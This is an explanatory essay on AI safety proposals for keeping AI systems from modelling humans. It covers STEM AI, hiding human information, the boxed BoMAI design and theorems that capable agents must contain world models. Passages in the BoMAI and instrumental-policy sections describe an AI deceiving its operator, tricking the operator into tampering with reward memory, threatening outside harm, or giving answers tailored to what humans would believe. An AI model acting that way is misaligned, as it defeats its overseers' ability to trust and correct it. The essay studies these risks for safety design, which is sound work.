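Arbital describes a simpler alternative, in which the system runs a known algorithm, doesn't improve itself, and needs human approval for each new subject it models. The difficulty is the amount of checking. If the system asked to model a new aspect of human behaviour once a second, it would make 86,400 requests a day, and checking them at five minutes each would occupy 900 people working eight-hour shifts. A commenter on the article doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety unless the world were very well coordinated. The commenter also thinks that if control over an AI fails as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in some other way.

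### An AI for science and engineering

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a system that would avoid the subject of people altogether. He called it STEM AI because developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which reveal part of what a network computes internally, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else.

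A system that considers only technical problems might still solve one of them by building another model, which could then think about people. Hubinger thought developers could deal with this either by preventing the system from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal or by ensuring that every such search was myopic. He hoped that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce, since modelling an agent such as a person may make a system more like an agent itself. Without such measures, he expected the most capable STEM AIs to develop goals that conflict with human interests.

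Technical work alone could be very valuable. Hubinger mentioned protein folding and nanotechnology, and Shah pointed to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as proof that AI can surpass people in some scientific work without modelling them. But a STEM AI couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human intentions, because its safety depends on not modelling people or what they want. Hubinger warned that it might produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without making that AI safer. He considered directing it towards whole-brain emulation, simulating a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work or help.

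Shah thought that STEM AI would carry less risk than methods that rely on human feedback if the system was only somewhat more capable than people, because a system that doesn't know about people is unlikely to deceive them successfully. He thought STEM AI would be the riskier approach if the system was vastly more capable. A system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, giving it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it, and it might learn quickly.

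### Keeping the questioners hidden

In *Avoiding the Instrumental Policy by Hiding Information about Humans* (2021), Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, considered hiding information about people from systems trained to answer questions, to encourage honest answers. Such a system can score well in training by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. Suppose an inspector asks the scheduler whether an aisle is clear. An honest scheduler reports what it has recorded about the aisle. One that follows the instrumental policy reports what the inspector would conclude from the camera, even if a pallet lies just out of view. The two give the same answer whenever the inspector's conclusion is correct, so training on those cases rewards both policies equally. If the system knew too little about people to predict them, honesty might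 be the easier policy to learn.

A system with no information about people could not learn the instrumental policy (predicting people's answers) by reusing an existing model of people. Christiano thinks some information will inevitably leak, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. For example, the shelf labels in a warehouse show which distinctions the staff care about. A system can use this knowledge to predict people's answers but may not use it to answer honestly, so training may produce a mixture of the two.

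Hiding information doesn't help if the system uses its observations to learn how to translate its own picture of the world into the human one. Training it to answer questions already gives it enough information to infer how people see the world. Christiano also objected that this approach is what security engineers call "security through obscurity", a defence that works only while certain facts stay secret. The facts would have to stay hidden from a learning system that becomes steadily more sophisticated. He preferred methods that work even when the AI has a good model of people, but said he might return to hiding information if those failed.

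It would also be hard to confirm that a system had no knowledge of people. A comment on the post considers using a probe to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, but the probe might have learned those facts in its own training. Researchers can normally check for this by randomly changing the hidden information and seeing whether the probe's answers change with it, but they can't repeat the training in worlds where people are different. They could instead limit how much the probe can learn, but then the system may hold the information in a form that the probe can't decode.

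### A sealed room and a penalty on memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a precise algorithm, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and a proof about its behaviour. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only the rewards of the current episode. An episode may include many actions, so BoMAI is myopic in a looser sense than a system that considers only its next move. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward is 0. BoMAI's rewards are therefore fixed before anything it has printed can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

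BoMAI's world model also has to reflect this, and BoMAI learns that model from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out that two models could fit the experience equally well as long as nobody has ever altered the computer's memory. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, it is the number stored in memory, which someone could alter after the operator leaves. If BoMAI adopted the second model, it might try to trick the operator into having the memory changed.

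Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use to rule out models of this kind. They represent each candidate model as a program with two work tapes. The program can use an unlimited tape between episodes, but during an episode it has only ℓ cells of memory. It must also produce each episode's rewards before the episode ends, so a program that makes the reward depend on later events outside the room has to calculate those events within the ℓ cells. BoMAI gives each program an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and plans with the single most probable program. If β is 0.01 and the tampering model needs five more cells than the harmless one, the penalty makes its weight 10 billion times smaller. Experience doesn't reduce that factor as long as the two models make the same predictions.

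The penalty still lets BoMAI learn about the outside world. A program can model that world in unlimited detail between episodes, as long as it treats the world as frozen during each episode. BoMAI also has a strong incentive to model the operator, who determines its rewards. The design therefore restricts when and for what purpose the system models the world, which is a different form of protection from the one Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

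The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption:

*For sufficiently small ε, with probability 1, at every episode i, every world model that is both non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after i uses more space than μ.*

Here μ is a perfectly accurate world model, and a model's space is the amount of memory ℓ it may use during an episode. A model is ε-accurate on-policy after i if, under the policy in use, its probability for any future course of events from episode i onwards is within ε of the true probability. A model is benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Given the assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

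The assumption can be false, even though a model of the room and the outside world seems bound to need more memory than a model of the room alone. This is because μ has to be right about every text that BoMAI might print, while a dangerous model only has to be right about the texts BoMAI does print. Suppose a perfect model of the room takes 1,000 cells, but 900 are enough to predict what happens when BoMAI behaves as usual. If a rough model of the outside world takes 50 cells, a dangerous program needs only 950, and the assumption is false. Reducing ε makes no difference, because this program makes no errors about what actually happens. BoMAI might still be safe, since a harmless program could use the same shortcut with 900 cells, and the penalty would favour it. It might therefore be enough to make the weaker assumption that for every dangerous program there is an equally accurate harmless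 one that uses less memory.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence that larger environments need more memory. They took ten simulated control tasks from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of learning programs. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median, using the width of its widest hidden layer as a measure of memory. They then compared that width with the number of dimensions in the task's state. The widths were 20 and 8 for the tasks with two and three dimensions, and 400 and 1,600 for two versions of a walking task with 24 dimensions. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between dimensions and width is about 0.9.

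This is weak evidence for the assumption. The smallest network that someone happened to submit may be much larger than the task requires, and a network that chooses actions well needn't predict its environment. The two walking tasks have the same number of dimensions, yet one network is four times as wide as the other. The tasks also differ in many ways besides size, while the assumption is about models of the same room with and without the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They propose comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but found no existing data for this.

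Even if the assumption holds, the proof covers only BoMAI's behaviour in the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm would also need far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

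BoMAI could still deceive its operator. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, and their correctness affects its reward only as far as the operator can judge it. In the transit example, its good-looking designs would therefore deserve less trust. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this a dangerous failure, because a BoMAI without ambitions outside the room allows people to find its mistakes and try again. In a later episode, for instance, they could ask for the best argument against its earlier proposal. That would help with many errors, but a faulty transit system can still hurt passengers if nobody finds the fault before construction. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

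### Giving such a system useful work

Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections to their own proposal, first asking what a system without human models would be for. Designers usually learn what is useful from human preferences. Without those preferences, someone has to turn each useful job into a precise task that makes no reference to people, without help from a system that models people. Even if a system mastered theorem proving or building objects atom by atom, it would be unclear how to use those abilities to make the future better. Everyone could have access to a powerful system and still not get a world that reflects their values, if the system did not take those values into account.

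It would also be hard to give instructions to an AI that does not model people. A written objective usually leaves out something that people care about. For example, a scheduler told to move pallets to the bay as fast as possible may block the fire exit if it takes the order literally. The usual remedy is to let the system infer what people meant, but so far that requires a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to do some jobs, and that those parts may contain information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

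A task may reveal something about people even when it seems to have nothing to do with them. The specification for a transit system, for example, would have to include something about where passengers want to go and what they will put up with. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its makers, especially if they designed it to represent some human problem. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that builders should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. They advise deciding early in a project, and suggest that training in a computer-generated world would be less likely to produce models of people than training on human text and video.

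The proposal attracted few followers. In early 2021 Garrabrant wrote that he had been promoting it for several years, including at conferences. He thought that others were doing even less work on the problem than the 2019 post had suggested, but he mainly blamed the lack of an alternative. When he pointed out that nearly every concrete plan for safe AI relied on models of people, his listeners asked what they should do instead, and he had no answer. He sketched one plan in which an AI without human models would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, which people would then use to run a safe procedure that needs more computing power than any ordinary machine has. He worried that if he offered such a plan, people would discuss how unrealistic it was and neglect the question it was meant to raise.

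By then he had also changed his main argument. He expected overseers to have great difficulty telling harmless reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, because the two look similar from the outside. Telling reasoning about transistors from reasoning about people seemed more feasible. A ban on modelling people would exclude much harmless thought, but overseers might be able to see when a system broke it. Garrabrant thought there was only a small probability that systems under such a ban could do enough to prevent a catastrophe. He still thought the approach deserved attention, since none of the others satisfied him.

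## The case that partial competence already requires a detailed model

A ban on modelling people makes sense only if a system can do useful work without modelling them. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it can, at least for systems with varied work. If a system can pursue goals with several steps, an outsider can reconstruct the transition function from its choices, even if it fails far more often than the best policy would. The result does not extend to one-step goals, where even perfect performance puts no bound on any transition probability.

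The theorem covers systems that are competent in the strict sense, with regret of at most δ on every goal up to depth n. It assumes full observation, reachable states, fixed probabilities and a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action given the same goal and history.

### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof builds on the question about twenty short-route trips, which let an outsider work out the jam rate when the scheduler was competent. Suppose now that the scheduler sometimes chooses badly. It receives a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If it opens by sending the cart along the short route, it succeeds when at most k of the next 20 short-route trips from the depot end in a jam. If it opens with the long route, it succeeds when more than k of them do. The opening move is only a declaration and doesn't count as one of the 20 trips.

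Each trip adds two sub-goals, first getting back to the depot and setting off by the short route, then seeing one of the permitted outcomes. The opening move adds one more, so N trips make a goal of depth 2N + 1, and 20 trips need a depth of 41.

After the opening move, the scheduler has little influence on the result. It has to keep bringing the cart back to the depot, and some policy does this with probability 1 because every state can lead to every other. The goal has no deadline, so slow returns don't reduce the chance of success. Each trip jams with probability p however the cart got back, so the number of jams, X, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin. The best possible chance of success is P(X ≤ k) after the short-route opening and P(X > k) after the other.

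A scheduler with regret of at most δ can pick the worse opening only if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. Now raise k from 0 to 20. "At most 20 jams" is certain, so the scheduler must bet on it by the end, and there is a first value of k, written k*, at which it bets on "at most k". Its bet at k*, together with the opposite bet just before, implies that

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

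When δ is 0, both right-hand sides are one half. So k* is the median number of jams, which lies within one jam of the average, 20p. A larger δ lowers the right-hand sides and allows more values of k*. If the true jam rate is 0.4, a scheduler with regret of 0.2 must still switch at exactly 8 jams. With regret of 0.5 it may switch at 7, 8 or 9, so an outsider who estimates the rate as k*/20 gets between 0.35 and 0.45. With regret of 0.9 it may switch anywhere from 5 to 11, and the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.55.

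To cover every probability and every number of trips, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its average. It shows that k* is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of Np. Dividing by N and writing the result in terms of goal depth gives the theorem's bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the policy. For P = 0.5, a depth of 11 and no regret, this is √(0.5/10), or about 0.22.

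| True probability | Goal depth | Tries | Regret | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 793 | 396 | 0 | 0.005 |

The case against the proposal rests mainly on the row with regret of 0.9. A system with that regret may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal the transition probabilities as precisely as a perfect system's choices would at a tenth of the depth. For any regret below 1, a large enough depth makes the error as small as one likes, so even a system that fails often must know the transition probabilities accurately if it stays within that regret at long horizons.

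For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If a transition has probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the system may treat the event as impossible. Suppose a fire alarm interrupts one trip in a hundred. The chance of no alarm in 25 trips is 0.78, so a perfect scheduler bets on "none", as it would if the alarm didn't exist. "At least one" becomes the better bet only from 69 trips, a depth of 139. Richens and colleagues conclude that systems with limited horizons or some regret need only a sparse model, which covers the common transitions and may leave out unlikely ones.

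### What the bound leaves open

The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that a weak system is ignorant. A scheduler that handles goals only up to depth 11 might still have an exact table of the warehouse, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Keeping goals shallow therefore removes a reason for the system to learn the table, but doesn't ensure that the system hasn't learned it.

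"Partial competence" also has an unusual meaning here. The system may fail often at each goal, but it must do reasonably well at all of them. If there is even one goal that another policy could achieve and the system has no chance of achieving, its worst-case regret is 1. The theorem can therefore apply to a system that often fails, but not to one that is competent at only a short list of goals, which is what the proposal to keep tasks narrow recommends.

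Richens and colleagues partly answer this by observing that the proof uses only a small fraction of the goals it assumes. It needs about one goal per try for each transition. In the larger warehouse the table has 2,000 entries, so 25 tries each would take about 50,000 goals, a tiny share of all the goals up to depth 51. With an accurate table, a planner can find a good policy for any well-defined objective without more data. The researchers infer that there must be sets of simple tasks that, once learned, give a system enough knowledge, in principle, to handle any other task in the same environment, and they suspect there are many such sets. A builder could therefore train a system on what looks like a modest list of either-or tasks and end up with one that has a detailed model of the whole warehouse.

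They also see an advantage for safety. Overseers often lack a good model of the environment in which a capable system works, which makes its plans hard to check. If the system's policy contains such a model, overseers could extract it and use it for their checks, and the extracted model would improve as the system became more capable. Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, wanted to prevent some of the system's knowledge from forming.

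### Testing the method on agents that sometimes fail

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. For simplicity, they used bets on runs of successes or failures, such as whether a move would succeed 50 times in a row or fail 40 times in a row.

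Every group of agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's condition never held. This is partly because long runs magnify small errors in an agent's estimates. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.52 and an agent estimates 0.49, an error of only 0.03. Given a choice between 100 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, the agent will choose the failures, which are about 3,000 times less likely, and its regret on that goal will be almost exactly 1.

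Despite these failures, the agents' average regret was low enough for the extraction to work. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average regret was no more than 0.04. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as the worst-case bound. In the deepest tests, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents with 10,000.

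Asking the same agent deeper questions reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and was still 0.031 at depth 600. The likely reason is the agents' limited experience. Ten thousand steps give about 100 visits to each state-action pair, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 visits is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure had therefore probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. This fits another result in the paper, that if a system has low regret relative to its own model of the world, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers that model with the same bound on the error.

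The agents in this experiment were model-based, however. Each one learned an explicit table of transitions and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure works even when an agent fails completely on some goals, but not that a system trained without an explicit table would form one.

### Random choices

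The original theorem does not cover policies that sometimes choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to them, provided δ is below one half. The outsider now looks at how often the scheduler chooses each opening. If one opening is clearly better, a policy with low regret must choose it more than half the time. With regret of 0.2, this applies whenever the better bet has more than a 0.625 chance of success. The outsider can therefore still locate the switch, but less precisely. For a transition with probability 0.5 and 25 tries, Cifuentes's bound with regret of 0.2 is about 0.21, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic policy.

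The limit is one half because tossing a coin for every opening move achieves at least half the best possible chance of success. This keeps regret on these bets at or below 0.5 at any depth, with no information about the jam rate. The claim that a system that often fails must still have a detailed model is therefore weaker for systems that randomise. A deterministic system with regret of 0.9 must know the table if its goals are deep enough, but the extended theorem doesn't guarantee this for a system that chooses at random and has regret of 0.5. Cifuentes attributes this limit to the proof's use of two-way bets, so goals with more alternatives might yield a stronger result.

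### Fewer and simpler goals

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that a system must handle. The jam-counting goals are long when written out, because "at most 8 jams in 20 trips" covers 263,950 different orders of jams and clear trips, and the whole either-or goal covers all 1,048,576. Cifuentes needs only goals that offer two sequences, such as "r jams in a row, or s clear trips in a row".

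With a jam rate of 0.4, a perfect scheduler prefers the goal of 11 jams in a row to that of 20 clear trips in a row, since 0.4¹¹ is slightly more than 0.6²⁰, but it prefers 20 clear trips to 12 jams. From these two choices, an outsider can infer that the jam rate is between about 0.398 and 0.412. With n tries, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. Cifuentes proved this only for deterministic policies and, when those are imperfect, only for regret below one half.

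These goals are simple, but nobody would want them achieved, and even the best policy gets 11 jams in a row about once in 24,000 attempts. Because regret is relative to the best policy, the theorem still requires the scheduler to choose correctly between two options that almost always fail. With the jam-counting goals, the better opening always succeeds at least half the time, but those goals are far more complicated than anything a warehouse would ask for. Both proofs therefore depend on goals that a narrow job is unlikely to include for their precision.

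### Systems that see only part of the world

In most real settings a system observes only part of the state. Richens and colleagues left this case open, and Cifuentes proved that the result for random policies still holds there. Suppose the scheduler has no sensors, so every state looks the same to it. It must still choose the better opening move, which requires knowing the jam rate. After that it can act at random, because the goal has no deadline and a random policy will, given enough time, keep reaching the depot and setting off by the short route. The scheduler could achieve its goal without any sign that it had done so.

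The result depends on goals that refer to the true state, such as whether a cart really jammed. If every goal referred only to what the system observes, a scheduler without sensors could be optimal while knowing nothing about the warehouse. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The first condition is the important one for a designer, because removing a sensor doesn't reduce the required knowledge if the trainers still score the system on what it can no longer see.

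Nayebi handles partial observation by defining the bets in terms of observations. Each test fixes a sequence of actions, and the system bets on whether a given event will show up in the observations that follow. If its average regret is low, it can't often bet the wrong way on tests where one answer is clearly more likely. This guarantees less than a full model, because Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best answer to every such test is the same although the probabilities differ. A scheduler can therefore be right every time about whether a pallet will probably arrive, yet give the same answers whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9.

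To recover the system's probabilities, the tests must offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Its choices show how much probability it assigns to the event. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of d, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

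The same bets show when a system needs memory. Suppose that two mornings look identical on the warehouse cameras, but on one of them the overnight log reported a broken forklift. The chance that a pallet will reach the bay by noon is 0.25 on that morning and 0.75 on the other. If the scheduler's memory doesn't distinguish the mornings, the scheduler must bet the same way on both. Even if it mixes its answers, it achieves on average two thirds of the best possible success, so its average regret is one third. Nayebi proves more generally that a system with low regret can't have a memory that merges histories requiring opposite, confident bets. The system must keep something like a belief about the unseen parts of the world that its tests depend on.

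### Competence on average

Nayebi's weaker requirement, low regret on average, also gives a result for fully observed environments. The average runs over jam-counting bets with a random state, action, outcome and threshold, and the policy itself may be random. The average error in the recovered table is then at most

t/√N + d/c, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Here N is the number of tries and d is the average regret. The numbers t and c depend on a margin the analyst can choose, and one choice gives t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67. With an average regret of 0.05 and 10,000 tries, the first two terms are 0.017 and 0.075. More tries reduce the first but not the second.

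Low average regret doesn't guarantee an accurate model of every transition, even when the goals are deep, whereas in the original theorem enough depth overcomes any regret below 1. Suppose a scheduler bets perfectly on 95 per cent of the transitions in the table and tosses a coin for the rest. A coin toss loses at most half the achievable success, so the average regret is at most 0.025, however deep the goals. The scheduler can therefore score very well on average while knowing nothing about one transition in twenty. Builders usually measure the average score, which leaves room for small areas of ignorance, possibly including one that a designer has chosen, but can't confirm that the system is ignorant there.

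Low regret on these bets reveals what will probably happen if the system takes a given action. Nayebi shows that even a perfect score doesn't in general reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the system had acted differently. The table would be the same whether the short route jams on the same days as the long route or on different days. A dispute over whether the scheduler caused a particular delay can therefore depend on facts that its tasks never required it to know.

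### One job under many conditions

The argument so far depends on the system handling a range of goals, but Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that a single task can also require a detailed model, if the system must do it well under enough different conditions. Levine (2026) explains the theorem in *Math for AI Safety*. The system makes a decision, and a known rule gives it a score that depends on the decision and on other variables linked by cause and effect. The decision doesn't change those variables, so the system has no chain of consequences to plan for. An observer alters the environment in many small ways, such as fixing one variable, reversing a yes-or-no variable or hiding one of the system's observations. The system is told which alteration is in force each time and must keep its regret at or below δ under all of them.

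Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two medical treatments, and the same reasoning works in the warehouse. Suppose the engineers block an aisle on a share α of days and tell the scheduler what α is, but the scheduler must choose a route before finding out whether the aisle is blocked that day. The route through the yard succeeds with probability 0.6 on any day, and the aisle route succeeds with probability 0.9 when the aisle is clear. As an observer raises α from 0, the scheduler switches from the aisle to the yard at α = 0.5. At that point the two routes must be equally good, so half of 0.9 plus half of the unknown probability equals 0.6. The aisle route must therefore succeed with probability 0.3 when the aisle is blocked.

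Richens and Everitt repeat this for mixtures of many alterations. If the system has no regret, the observer can recover exactly which variables cause which and the joint probabilities of everything that influences the score. If the system has small regret, the error grows in proportion to δ. The theorem holds for almost all environments of this type. Exceptions include exact ties and influences that cancel out. Like the main theorem, it does not establish how the system represents that information.

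A thermostat works without a model of its surroundings only because they don't change. Levine points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. A controller that worked with any wiring would need to know which device does what. Restricting a system to one goal therefore reduces the knowledge it needs less than it might seem, if the system has to handle a new lift, a new layout and a new sorting machine without retraining.

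The theorem recovers only the variables that influence the score, so a system with one job can remain ignorant of everything that doesn't affect its result, however much conditions change. It also assumes low regret under a large family of alterations. A system that must handle only three known layouts faces far fewer comparisons, and each comparison reveals at most one relation between the probabilities.

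### Distinctions that no goal tests

The proof of the main theorem reconstructs the table one entry at a time. To estimate how often the short route from the depot jams, it uses only goals that count those jams. A scheduler needs to know only that frequency to do well at them. This follows from Cifuentes's argument about random wandering, because a random policy does as well as any other after the scheduler's opening move. The same policy would still be optimal for every bet about these jams if we changed every other entry in the table, provided the cart could still get from any state to any other.

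If the scheduler's goals include bets on ten of the 2,000 entries, it must know those ten, plus anything that follows from each row adding up to one. The other entries stay free. The theorem covers the full table only because it assumes competence at bets on every entry. This agrees with the counts of free numbers for value-equivalent models, and with the few bits of information that Harwood and colleagues found in the optimal policy for a single reward.

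Ordinary jobs also don't require most entries in an AI's world model to be accurate. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. Suppose the repair has three steps that each succeed with probability 0.8, so the whole repair succeeds with probability 0.51, and the robot can find an engineer with probability 0.6. If the robot goes for the engineer, an outsider learns only that this is probably the better choice. The robot could believe that each repair step succeeds with probability 0.5, or even 0.1, and still choose correctly. It needs accurate figures only if its other tasks require it to compare the same steps with many other alternatives.

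Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, give a formal version of the theorem for a system that is competent in only part of the world. They define an affordance as a situation paired with an action that achieves its intended result there. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block when it is next to the block, but not from across the room. They prove that a system that plans well over its affordances must encode a partial world model, which gives the transition probabilities for those pairings. The theorem does not cover other pairings.

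The guarantee limits the chance of a large error. Suppose a deterministic system's probability of success on tasks of depth 100 is within 0.2 of the best possible, except on 5 per cent of tasks. Then the probability that a given entry in the recovered partial model is wrong by more than about 0.11 is at most 3 per cent. The proof makes the strong assumption that the exceptions are independent of each other, so failure at one task makes failure at another no more likely. The guarantee wouldn't apply to a scheduler that builders had deliberately kept from learning about the loading dock, because it would fail at dock tasks together.

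Khetarpal and colleagues also tested partial models in a simulated tabletop task, in which a robot had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and the robot searched through possible sequences of actions. When the search was limited to actions the language model had listed as feasible, it found a rewarding arrangement of three blocks in an average of 2.75 simulations. A search over all actions used up its budget of four simulations without finding one. The restricted search also did better with five and seven blocks, but these are averages over only four runs. In a separate test, the search failed badly when the list of feasible actions contained errors, even with a perfect simulator, which shows the danger of leaving out the wrong things.

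A distinction can matter to a system's goals even if none of them refers to it. Suppose that no goal refers to the supervisor, but the short route succeeds with probability 0.8 when she is away and only 0.3 when she is on duty, because she stops carts to check them. She is on duty half the time. If the goal is one successful trip, a scheduler that ignores her succeeds with probability 0.55, while one that waits for her to leave succeeds with probability 0.8. The first scheduler's regret is 0.31. Ignoring her causes more regret when the goal is deeper. If the goal is five successful trips in a row, and her presence varies independently from trip to trip, the probabilities of success are 0.05 and 0.33, and the regret is 0.85.

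Even then, the scheduler needs to know only as much about the supervisor as its goal requires. With no deadline, it can check whether she is there and wait if she is, without knowing her timetable. If the five trips have to be finished by noon, it also needs to estimate when she will leave.

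## The case that narrow systems will lose to general ones

A designer can keep the scheduler's goals so few and so short that it needs very little information about the supervisor. But the warehouse's owner decides which scheduler to buy. If a rival system does the scheduling for less money and also orders stock, answers customers and plans next month's shifts, no one will buy the narrow scheduler, however safe it is.

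General systems may outcompete narrow ones because they can use what they learned for one job in another, and their developers can spread the cost of training over more customers. They may also handle long jobs that a narrow system could do only in pieces, which someone else would have to put together.

### One model for many jobs

Machine translation offers an early example of a general system reusing what it learns across tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a single network that Google's researchers trained to translate 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), no more than a network for one pair, and it translated each pair only slightly worse than the best single-pair networks. Sentences with the same meaning had similar encodings inside the network whatever their language, so what it learned from one language could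 help with another.

Reuse can also make a broad model cheaper. Suppose a broad model costs £100 million to train and £1 million to adapt to each new job, while a narrow model costs £5 million to train from scratch. The broad model is then cheaper for more than 25 jobs. A developer with thousands of customers will choose it even if each customer wants only one thing from it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report made it easy to imagine developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, because the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

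In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines an extreme case of reuse, where a company trains one model on software development, novel-writing, games, forecasting and much else, then deploys copies that specialise on the job. She chose this scenario partly because it is simple to analyse. She thought more specialisation was most likely, with different models dividing the work.

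Mathematics allows a rough comparison between specialized and general systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built to prove theorems, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, scored 35 on the new problems, working from the ordinary text within the pupils' time limit. The problems differed, and the company had given Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, so generality doesn't explain the whole gain. But being able to work without a translator makes a general system more useful to customers who describe their problems in plain English.

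Narrow systems still win where a job has fixed rules and an exact score. Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that Stockfish, a chess program with many hand-designed features, beats programs that taught themselves the game by reinforcement learning. They also point out that a $10 calculator does arithmetic beyond any person. Replacing either with a general model would be wasteful, but a general model can easily use both. Narrow systems may therefore survive as tools for general ones, but this would not limit what the general ones know about the world.

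### Tools and agents

The best-known argument that restricted systems will lose is about limits on what a system may do, not on how many subjects it covers. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the term "Tool AI" in 2011, compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool shows its answer, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work as a tool and still be extraordinarily useful, with people making the decisions.

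Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will outcompete tools, first because people are slow. If a scheduler takes one second to plan a move and a clerk takes nine seconds to approve it, making the planning instant would save only a tenth of the time, while removing the clerk would save nine tenths. As the scheduler gets faster, the clerk accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. In high-speed financial trading, if a person accounted for half the delay, speeding up the program could never make the whole process more than twice as fast, so no profitable firm can allow much human checking.

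The clerk may also stop improving the decisions. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better, even when the goal is only to answer questions. Suppose the warehouse wants to find the load at which a cart's battery fails, to within 1 per cent of the possible range. It would need about 100 trips at random loads, but only seven if the system chose each load itself and always tried the middle of the remaining range. Choosing what to learn from, how long to compute and which outside software to use are all actions in this sense. Experts avoid the worst mistakes,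 so logs of their behaviour leave gaps, and a system trained only on those logs may behave bizarrely outside routine use. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the system has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. With unlimited capacity, an analogous argument would show that the best general system is at least as good as the best narrow one, since it can ignore its other abilities. But in experiments by Grimm and colleagues on models of limited size, accuracy about irrelevant things used up capacity that the planner needed.

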